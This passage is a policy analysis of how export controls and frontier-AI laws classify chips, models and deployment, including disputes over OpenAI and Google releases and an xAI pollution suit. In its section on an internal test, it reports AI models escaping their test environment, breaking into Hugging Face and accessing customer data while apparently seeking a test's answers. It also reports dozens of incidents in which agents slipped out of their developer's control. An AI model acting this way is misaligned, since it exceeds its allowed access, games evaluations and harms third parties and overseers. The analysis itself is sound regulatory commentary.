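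Chinese customers could stock up during those periods, and a rule announced in advance gives them a last chance to do so. When a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security for longer delays before new rules took effect, it replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and supercomputer parts. The Bureau allowed 30 days for most of the 2023 rule, but on October 23, 2023 the government told Nvidia that the license requirement for the most powerful data-center chips applied immediately.

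OPB cites a report that leading Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025 because they expected controls. That figure probably includes many orders that Nvidia never filled. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended on April 27 and had to forgo another $2.5 billion. The sudden notice therefore seems to have stopped much of the stockpiling, though it could not affect chips already delivered.

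Even a perfectly timed change to an export limit doesn't recover chips already sold. H800s exported legally in 2023 can train models for years. A weak initial rule therefore does more damage when it governs chip exports than when it sets something like the EU's compute threshold, where providers have continuing duties that regulators can change.

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 restriction lasted about three months in its strict form. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the administration told Nvidia in July 2025 that it could resume sales. The first licenses followed in August but brought in only about $60 million (Nvidia, 2026). TrendForce reported that Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitical tension and Chinese competition for the weak orders.

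The government then began to license the H200, a version of the H100 with larger and faster memory. The H200 has the same computing performance as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and its TPP is more than three times the 2023 license threshold. Because the government was licensing the chip, Nvidia did not need to redesign it to fall under the threshold. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), House records list approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, all marked "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

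China then became the obstacle. By May 2026 the Bureau had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August, but most of the chips that the US had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November 18, Nvidia had reportedly stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

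Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay outside China, and the Bureau noted in 2023 that they were using data centers abroad. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new rule in November 2026 restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licenses for five more countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026). A chipmaker can't avoid restrictions on where its chips go by slowing their links, but the government still has to define which chips the restrictions cover.

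## When does a model count as frontier, new or deployed?

Exporters and officials can calculate whether a chip exceeds a limit, but the laws on AI models also depend on words that need more interpretation. A developer's duties can depend on whether its model is "frontier", whether a changed version is a new model, and whether the company has deployed it. A developer can easily relabel a model to avoid some duties, because it doesn't have to change the model itself. In most disputes so far, the company accused of relabelling had also written the category.

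### Frontier models and large developers

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks, so a weather-forecasting model stays outside both laws however much compute it used. Whether a model was "designed for" generality depends partly on the developer's intentions, so a company could try to describe a general model as a specialized one, though no developer is known to have done so.

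Any company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A *large* frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and summarize its risk assessments.

A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, or anyone under the same control. A lab with $200 million in annual revenue is therefore large if a parent company with $50 billion in revenue controls it. The owner can't avoid this by putting research and sales in separate companies, as the French firm could when it became two companies of 25, because the law adds their revenue together.

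If four investors each own a quarter of the lab and none controls it, only the lab's own $200 million counts, even if they have put in billions. Neither law defines control, so it is arguable whether a cloud company controls the lab if it has a large minority stake, a board seat and a contract to supply all the lab's computers. The lab could also license its model to an unrelated distributor, which would book most of the sales while the lab recorded only royalties. There is no record of anyone using these gaps.

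The revenue test also lags behind growth. A lab that earns $200 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 doesn't count as large until January 2028. A lab that sells nothing and has no affiliates with revenue never counts as large, however capable its models are.

New York originally measured spending instead. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model counted as frontier only if it used 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. A developer counted as large if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that law in December 2025 and a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The rewrite replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends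 the RAISE Act*.

As computing prices fell, the spending test would have stopped covering some models even if no developer tried to avoid it. At half its top speed, an Nvidia H100 needs about 56 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At $2 an hour, that run costs about $112 million and the model is covered, but at $1.50 an hour it costs $84 million and the model isn't. Developers would also have assessed the cost themselves and counted only the final training run. Revenue is easier for outsiders to check, since companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. But the revenue test misses a rich lab with no sales, which a spending test would have covered.

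In New York's amended text, a "person" can still be a "group of persons acting in concert" (New York State Senate, 2026), which would help against companies that deliberately split up a training project. The State of California has told its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to change the law.

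### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card, the safety testing report it usually publishes with a major model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. In its announcement, OpenAI described the model as better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, across the board, particularly at coding.

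Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, replied that system cards are voluntary but are the industry's main tool for transparency about testing. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that better performance made a safety report more important. OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the model introduced no new kinds of input or output and did not surpass o3, a more capable OpenAI model that did have a system card.

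That is a reasonable argument about risk. If a company has tested its strongest model thoroughly, a weaker one probably adds little danger. It works less well as an account of GPT-4.1's release, because o3 came out two days later. The argument also makes "frontier" a relative term. Any model stops being frontier once the same company has a better one, even if the older model is still more capable than almost everything else on the market.

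OpenAI broke no law, since SB 53 didn't exist yet and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had not started. Whether it broke a voluntary promise depends on how one reads the commitments that it and other companies made at the White House in July 2023. They promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" that were more powerful than the industry frontier, and the text gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. If the frontier stays where it was in 2023, OpenAI should have published a report on GPT-4.1. If it moves as models improve, OpenAI can argue that the promise didn't cover GPT-4.1. The fixed reading seems more natural, because the text names particular models, but under it the promise would eventually cover quite ordinary models.

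SB 53 sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, so a model released now that exceeds it is frontier even if the developer has since built a better one or doesn't call it frontier. Outsiders still couldn't check a case like GPT-4.1, because OpenAI never published the model's training compute.

### When does a changed model become a new one?

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new model, with legal duties that cover only what it changed. The indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

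If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took to train, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model that poses systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is usually lower than a third of the compute actually used, so not knowing rarely helps the modifier.

Suppose Company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it for anyone to download. Company B trains it further with 2 × 10^25 operations and, six months later, with another 2 × 10^25. B's position depends on how one does the comparison:

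| What one compares | Share | Is B a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Each round with A's original | 22% | no |
| The later round with the model B already had | 18% | no |
| Both rounds together with A's original | 44% | yes |

The guidelines give no clear rule for a series of modifications. Adding them up fits the purpose better and matches how the Commission treats a provider's work on its own model. If each one were counted separately, a company could add just under a third of the model's current total compute each time. After three rounds, the model would have used almost 2.4 times its original compute (4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3) without the company ever becoming a provider. Nobody is known to have used this gap either.

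The size of the threshold matters more than the rule for adding up compute. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to greatly improve R1-Zero's performance in mathematics, with about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If a different company had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed well under the one-third threshold. The threshold exempts the many small firms that adjust a model for their own use, but it also exempts a firm that changes what the model can do.

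Under SB 53, read literally, the same example has a frontier model but no frontier developer. After B's first round, the model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing on the model to cross the threshold, and A used 9 × 10^25 operations and B used 2 × 10^25.

A court could avoid that result by crediting A's compute to B, since the law's counting rule includes the original training run when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". But anyone who slightly modified a very large open model would then become a frontier developer, although the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The EU's proportional test avoids both results. New York's language on persons acting in concert would help only if A and B had planned the work together.

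California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount of compute to decide when a fine-tuned model counted as new. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a distinct covered model, while one with less fine-tuning would have counted as a derivative of the original. That threshold is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much. A fixed number therefore catches more modifications as models grow, which may be an advantage now that small amounts of later training can matter so much.

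Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act has a numerical test for changes that a developer makes to its own model. A developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but it decides for itself which changes are substantial. A large developer must explain in advance, in its published safety framework, how it makes that decision. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to state a criterion.

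### Distilled models in New York

The original RAISE Act also covered some models far below the compute threshold. A model made by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half speed, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations.

This answered the worry that a strong student could fall below a threshold its teacher had crossed. But the definition covered only "supervised" techniques in which a larger model helps train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have tried to avoid it by making the student as large as the teacher, or by claiming that the student was noticeably less capable. The teacher also had to qualify as a frontier model by its own compute and cost, so a student trained by another student would have been exempt.

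New York dropped the clause on distilled models before it took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of a covered model. A distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, which raises the threshold for such models more than twentyfold. The change makes it easier to comply with both states' laws, but neither law takes into account which model a distilled model learned from.

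### What counts as deployment?

Under both state laws, a company deploys a model when it lets an outside party use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. Under the EU's AI Act, the test is instead when a provider first places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

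| Who gets the model | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| The public, as a "preview" or "experiment" | deployed | on the market, even if free |
| Selected customers | deployed, unless testing is the main purpose | on the market |
| Outside safety testers | not deployed | generally not on the market |
| Only the developer's staff | not deployed, though some duties apply | depends on the use |

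Under all of these definitions, a company that opens a model to the public has deployed it, even if it calls the launch a preview. The two states' definitions leave more room for argument when only selected customers get access. If 500 businesses get early access, use the model in their daily work and send back comments, the company could say that evaluation was the main purpose. A regulator would have to look at what the customers did with the model.

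The original and final versions of the RAISE Act differ most on internal use. The original definition of "deploy" began "to use a frontier model", with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. A company that used an unreleased model to write its software would have had to meet the same conditions as for a public launch. The final definition, like California's, covers only access by third parties. Large developers must still address internal use in their frameworks and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of the catastrophic risks it creates. The public doesn't see those summaries, so a developer can use its strongest model in-house for a year without publishing a report on it.

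The EU's position on internal use depends on a recital, which says the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that screens job applicants clearly affects rights. It is less clear whether a model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is "essential" to that product, and the answer could decide whether a lab's best unreleased model counts as on the market.

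### Google's "experimental" Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it experimental. Subscribers to its paid chatbot plan and developers using a Google website could use it immediately, and within days anyone with the free app could too. Google published no model card, its equivalent of a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. She said Google released such models in a limited way to gather feedback, had already done safety testing, and would publish the card when the model became generally available.

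Google published a six-page card on April 16, before general availability but 22 days after the launch. Critics found it lacking in detail, and a longer technical report followed at the end of the month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments that it and other AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included being open about how they assess risks. Google said it was meeting those commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

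A release to everyone with a free app is hardly limited, though staged releases have some merit because a company learns things from early users that it can't learn in a laboratory. A safety report is most useful when people first start using a model. Google broke no law, because none of these laws' duties applied in March 2025. The White House promise covered "public releases" with no exception for experiments, but it set no deadline. It is probably fairest to say that Google kept that promise late.

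SB 53 now requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the same 22-day delay would break the law if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. High is a risk level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own scheme for deciding which safeguards its models need.

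According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a model with high cybersecurity risk going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards in place at launch. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so a developer that breaks its own rules can now be in breach of state law.

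OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in its tests and that internal experts agreed. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. It also acknowledged having no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relying on proxies.

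The timing weakens OpenAI's reading, because the company clarified the rule in the same document that applied it to a new product. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed it or updated it before the release. SB 53 makes updating fairly easy, since a large developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

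OpenAI also used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough. For autonomy, it required tests to demonstrate the ability, and they had not. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard to both, the safeguards might have been necessary even on its own reading.

The evidence on autonomy is mixed. In simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor succeeded in eight, and the system card describes the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate set run by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI also ruled out the possibility that the model could match a mid-career research engineer. The company's factual claim is therefore plausible, but it rests on proxy tests.

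If the Midas Project is right, this was relabelling, since the company's reading moved the same model into a category with fewer safeguards. SB 53 excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework, so an honest misreading could still be a violation. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state does not appear to have announced any finding since, and the violation remains an allegation.

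### Two frameworks and missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. In it, the company said it would assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts these as three more violations.

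OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. It assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level.

This defense works best for the dangers that both documents cover, where OpenAI can say it did the assessment under another name. It is weakest on loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework. So unless OpenAI can show that the May document was never a commitment, it either did not make the loss-of-control assessment it had promised or did not publish the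 summary. Denying the commitment would be awkward, because the company needs a framework to comply with the law. Here too, the allegation is of lawbreaking, and no authority has publicly ruled on it.

### Hacking during an internal test

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face said the models accessed five customer datasets and were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

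The definition of "deploy" was only part of the reason. OpenAI didn't have to publish a report because it hadn't given the models to third parties. But SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents also covers models that haven't been deployed, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. This incident fell outside that duty because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

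Another reporting category could arguably have applied. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls, even if no one is hurt, when this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but it is doubtful that exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer, and the law excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. This is a gap in the law rather than gaming, because no one arranged the events to avoid a report.

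OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to extend it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents, such as break-ins, while models are being trained and evaluated. Darren Kimura, head of the AI company AI Squared, said the extra cost could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI's proposal would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face attack, but might leave out an escape in which a model only damaged or misused the developer's own systems.

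California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply whether or not a model is frontier, new or deployed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models, and that it missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Part of that difference may come from what the company counted as an incident. OpenAI has said that it is isolating its test environments better and adding monitoring. The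 court has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law.

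## Who decides how something is classified, and who can challenge it?

The effect of a definition depends partly on who gets to apply it. Only California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking SB 53, so the Midas Project could do little about OpenAI's releases beyond publicizing its allegations. The NAACP, however, could sue xAI under the Clean Air Act when it disagreed with Mississippi about the company's turbines. The state regulator had let the turbines run under an exemption for "mobile sources", and fifteen months later a federal judge held that the same wording didn't cover them.

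### Four days in July

The regulator answered xAI's letter in four days, relying on the company's own description. The NAACP points out that neither letter cited any law exempting temporary turbines. Neighbors had no chance to object, because a company that needs no permit doesn't file an application for them to comment on.

Officials who classify things also face more pressure to waive a permit than to require one. A company wrongly told it needs a permit will complain and perhaps sue, while the people who breathe the exhaust may not learn for months that a permit was wrongly waived. Mississippi also had its own stake in the outcome. It later said that shutting down the turbines would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". That may well be true, and it is an argument for deciding permit applications quickly, but it has no bearing on whether a turbine is mobile.

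### How the neighbors got into court

The Clean Air Act lets private people and groups sue polluters in federal court through citizen suits. For some claims, they must first give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and EPA. If EPA or the state files its own case and pursues it diligently, the citizens can't bring theirs. Neither EPA nor the state sued over the turbines, and the NAACP filed its case exactly 60 days after its notice. Any penalties the judge imposes will go to the US Treasury.

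Plaintiffs must also show that the pollution harms them, and an organization can do this through its members. The NAACP named several who live near the plant, two of them less than a mile away. It also cited xAI's permit application, in which the company's modeling for its future, cleaner plant showed pollution above the levels regulators treat as significant as far as 20 kilometers from the stacks. The first 27 temporary turbines could emit about four times as much nitrogen oxide as the future plant.

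Because liability under the Act is strict, the NAACP doesn't have to prove that xAI knew it needed a permit or meant to avoid one. The NAACP also argues that whoever claims an exemption must prove that it applies, citing Supreme Court decisions from 1948 and 2001, neither of them about pollution. That rule would help the NAACP most where the facts are uncertain and the company holds the evidence. For example, xAI would have to show that each turbine was going to leave within 12 months. The rule probably made little difference to whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source, because that is a question of law, which judges decide for themselves.

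### What the state's answer was worth

Judge Brown held that the state's view did not bind the court, even though, as Stan reports, the state had "fairly notified" xAI of it. The NAACP had argued for this result, citing a 2002 appeals-court decision that allowed a citizen suit after a state agency had decided that no permit was necessary. If a state's letter could settle the question, citizens would lose their right to sue in cases where the regulator was wrong.

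This is hard on companies, which can ask the right agency, get a clear written answer, build accordingly and still owe penalties. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* advises treating a state's approval as "important but not conclusive", particularly where federal rules or EPA statements conflict with it. The advice fits xAI's case because EPA's definition of a stationary turbine had covered trailer-mounted units since 2006. EPA also gives written answers on whether its turbine standards cover a particular machine, and there is no sign that xAI asked for one.

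Good faith can lower the penalty, but the Act also requires judges to consider the economic benefit of the violation. xAI asked before it built, which supports a lower penalty, but it then gained many months of computing, which supports a higher one.

### The Justice Department's attempt to end the suit

On June 15, 2026, the federal government asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) includes a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that xAI's model Grok was one of only three suitable for critical work on the military's Secret and Top Secret networks. US forces had used Grok through a targeting system to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley wrote that limits on xAI's energy supply or spare computing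 power would severely affect many of the Pentagon's tools.

The department did not ask Brown to weigh this evidence. It argued that the government may decide for its own reasons not to enforce a law and that courts can't review the decision. Its legal case had two parts:

- **The statute.** The Act lets the government join any citizen suit "as a matter of right", and a plaintiff can normally drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. The department argued that it could therefore drop this one, since Congress meant citizens to supplement public enforcement and not to override it.
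- **The Constitution.** Article II gives the power to execute federal law to the President, and that includes choosing whom to pursue. On this view, a private group that seeks fines for the Treasury against the government's wishes is using the President's power.

The department's best authority on the statute is a 1987 Supreme Court decision about the similar Clean Water Act. The Court gave the example of a regulator that orders a violator to comply and agrees to waive the fines. If citizens could then sue for the fines, regulators would lose much of their room to bargain. That worry is sensible, but the regulator in the example had at least ordered the company to comply, while Mississippi had told xAI that there was nothing to comply with.

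Greenberg Traurig makes a similar distinction between choosing not to enforce a duty and deciding that no duty exists. The firm also sees a problem with the department's claim that EPA had rejected the NAACP's theory. A court might give EPA's view little weight if the rejection was only informal, and the NAACP could probably challenge it in court if it was a firm decision. And EPA had written in January that a turbine on a trailer can still be stationary.

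The NAACP answered that no court had accepted such a power to dismiss. The department relied partly on a 2023 Supreme Court case in which the government ended a private fraud suit. That suit arose under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and, unlike the Clean Air Act, expressly allows the government to dismiss their cases.

The motion also had a technical flaw, because the Act gives the right to intervene to EPA's administrator and the Justice Department had filed in the name of the United States. In July the department said that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, also backed the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*).

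### The two October rulings

On September 18, before Brown had ruled, the government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, arguing that her delay amounted to a refusal. In an October 12 brief supporting the appeal, xAI said the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny. The Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case.

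On October 19, Brown let the government join the suit but not end it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would give it the power to end the suit (quotation from Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). According to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), she also held that the September appeal was premature and told the government to file a formal pleading by October 23 if it wanted to take part.

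It filed that day and asked her to declare that it had the power she had just rejected. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) describes the filing as a claim against the NAACP itself. The filing may have been meant partly to preserve the argument for a higher court.

Brown ruled on xAI's own motion on October 30. xAI had disputed whether the Act entitled the NAACP to sue, and Brown found that it did, according to Ireland (2026), *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*. She also rejected the claim that citizen suits take over the President's role. She wrote that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power." For the same reason, she found no breach of the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government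 power to private parties.

The weak point in that reasoning is that the fines go to the Treasury. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such fines can still remedy a plaintiff's injury, because they deter the polluter from polluting again. The Justice Department accepted that this decision bound Brown but reserved the right to argue on appeal that it was wrong. The Fifth Circuit might be receptive. In a 2024 citizen suit against ExxonMobil, eight of its judges joined an opinion warning that such suits could usurp the executive's role. Seven joined an opinion finding no such problem, partly because the government supported that suit.

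No appeal from either October ruling was publicly known by early December. xAI would normally need permission to appeal before the case ends. The national-security argument still applies more narrowly, because a judge asked to halt the turbines must consider the public interest, and the Pentagon's needs are relevant to that.

The suit has been slow. By the time Brown ruled that the turbines were not mobile, the 12 months the state had allowed the first of them had already run out. She had scheduled a hearing for August 24 on the NAACP's request to stop the plant while the case continued, but no decision has been reported.

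### Who checks an AI developer's answer?

Under the AI laws, a model developer decides for itself whether they apply, so it doesn't need a letter like the one xAI got.

| | Who classifies first | Who can enforce | Can private parties sue over a wrong classification? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | company or state regulator | EPA, the state, citizens | yes | $124,426 a day for each violation |
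| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | developer | European Commission | not under the Act itself | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | developer | state attorney general | no | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | developer | state attorney general | no | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In the EU, a developer that wrongly concludes that it stayed below the compute threshold won't notify the Commission, so the Commission has to learn about the mistake some other way. The Commission's AI Office can receive alerts from a panel of independent scientists and complaints from companies that build products on the model. If the Commission finds that a developer should have notified it about a model, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand documents, test models, request access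 to source code, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

These are stronger investigative powers than the NAACP has, and a regulator can use them without showing that anyone was harmed. But outsiders can't do much if the Commission accepts a bad argument. Approved consumer organizations can bring group actions in national courts over breaches of the Act that harm consumers, though it would be hard to present a miscounted training run as that kind of breach.

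California and New York give outsiders fewer ways to challenge a classification. Neither state requires developers to report a model's training compute, so an attorney general who suspected a false count would have to demand the records. California does let members of the public report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. A developer's customers might also try suing under the state's general unfair competition law, but they would need to have lost money.

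A developer that gets a favorable answer from an official is therefore safer than xAI was. Mississippi advised xAI, but EPA and the NAACP could both bring their own claims. In California, if the attorney general accepts a developer's reading of "frontier model", nobody else can bring a case under SB 53. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission would have trouble fining a company for following them. If Mississippi's turbine exemption had worked this way, the two-paragraph letter would probably have settled the matter.

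Legislators had reasons to keep private parties out. A rival could sue a developer to slow it down or to see its training methods, and a nonprofit might choose its targets for publicity. The Justice Department's worry about plaintiffs who don't have to consider the wider consequences applies here too. Private suits would also be hard to bring in US federal court, where a plaintiff must have a concrete injury. People who live near the turbines breathe the exhaust, but an unreported model doesn't harm any identifiable person until something goes wrong. State courts set their own rules on who can sue.

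### Employees as witnesses

Since outsiders can't see a training run, employees may be the only people who know that a developer has miscounted the compute it used. SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law or that its work poses a serious danger, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the compute records may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations to the government.

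The only private lawsuit that SB 53 provides for is one by a protected employee who suffers retaliation. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. As in the NAACP's argument about exemptions, the burden falls on the side that holds the evidence.

New York relies on its general whistleblower law. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

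### What can outsiders see?

The NAACP could build its case without xAI's help, using aerial photographs, manufacturers' specifications and the consultant's emails to the state. Thermal drone footage from the news organization Floodlight, shown on Earthjustice's case page, also indicated that turbines were running.

That was enough because a source is major if it *could* emit 250 tons a year, so the number and type of turbines nearly settle the question. Compute thresholds depend on the operations a developer actually used on one model, which a photograph can't show. Suppose an analyst works out from building permits, power lines and cooling equipment that a data center holds 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At half speed, those chips perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The developer could have used them for a month on one model above California's threshold, on four models that each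 stayed well below it, or on answering customers' questions.

Independent researchers can estimate a model's training compute by combining the size of a data center with what the company says about the model, and by comparing the model's test results with those of models whose compute is public. These estimates are imprecise. If an estimate of 8 × 10^25 operations could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure lies between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26. The model would then be above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but could be on either side of California's 10^26. Such an estimate could justify an investigation, but a court would probably want the company's records.

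Anyone with access to a released model can test what it can do, which is closer to the risk that lawmakers care about, but strong results don't reveal how much compute went into the model. Outsiders can't test a model that only the developer's staff use, so they depend on documents the company publishes. The Midas Project relied on such documents when it compared OpenAI's framework with the company's report on GPT-5.3-Codex.

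If a developer rents its computers, the cloud company has its own records of how many chips ran and for how long, but it may not know whether two long jobs trained one model or two. If the developer owns its data centers, there is no cloud company to keep such records.

An auditor with access to the developer's job logs could do much better by adding up the chip-hours for each stage of training and checking that the developer left none out. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed. Even a good audit has limits, because the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor can check only the logs it receives.

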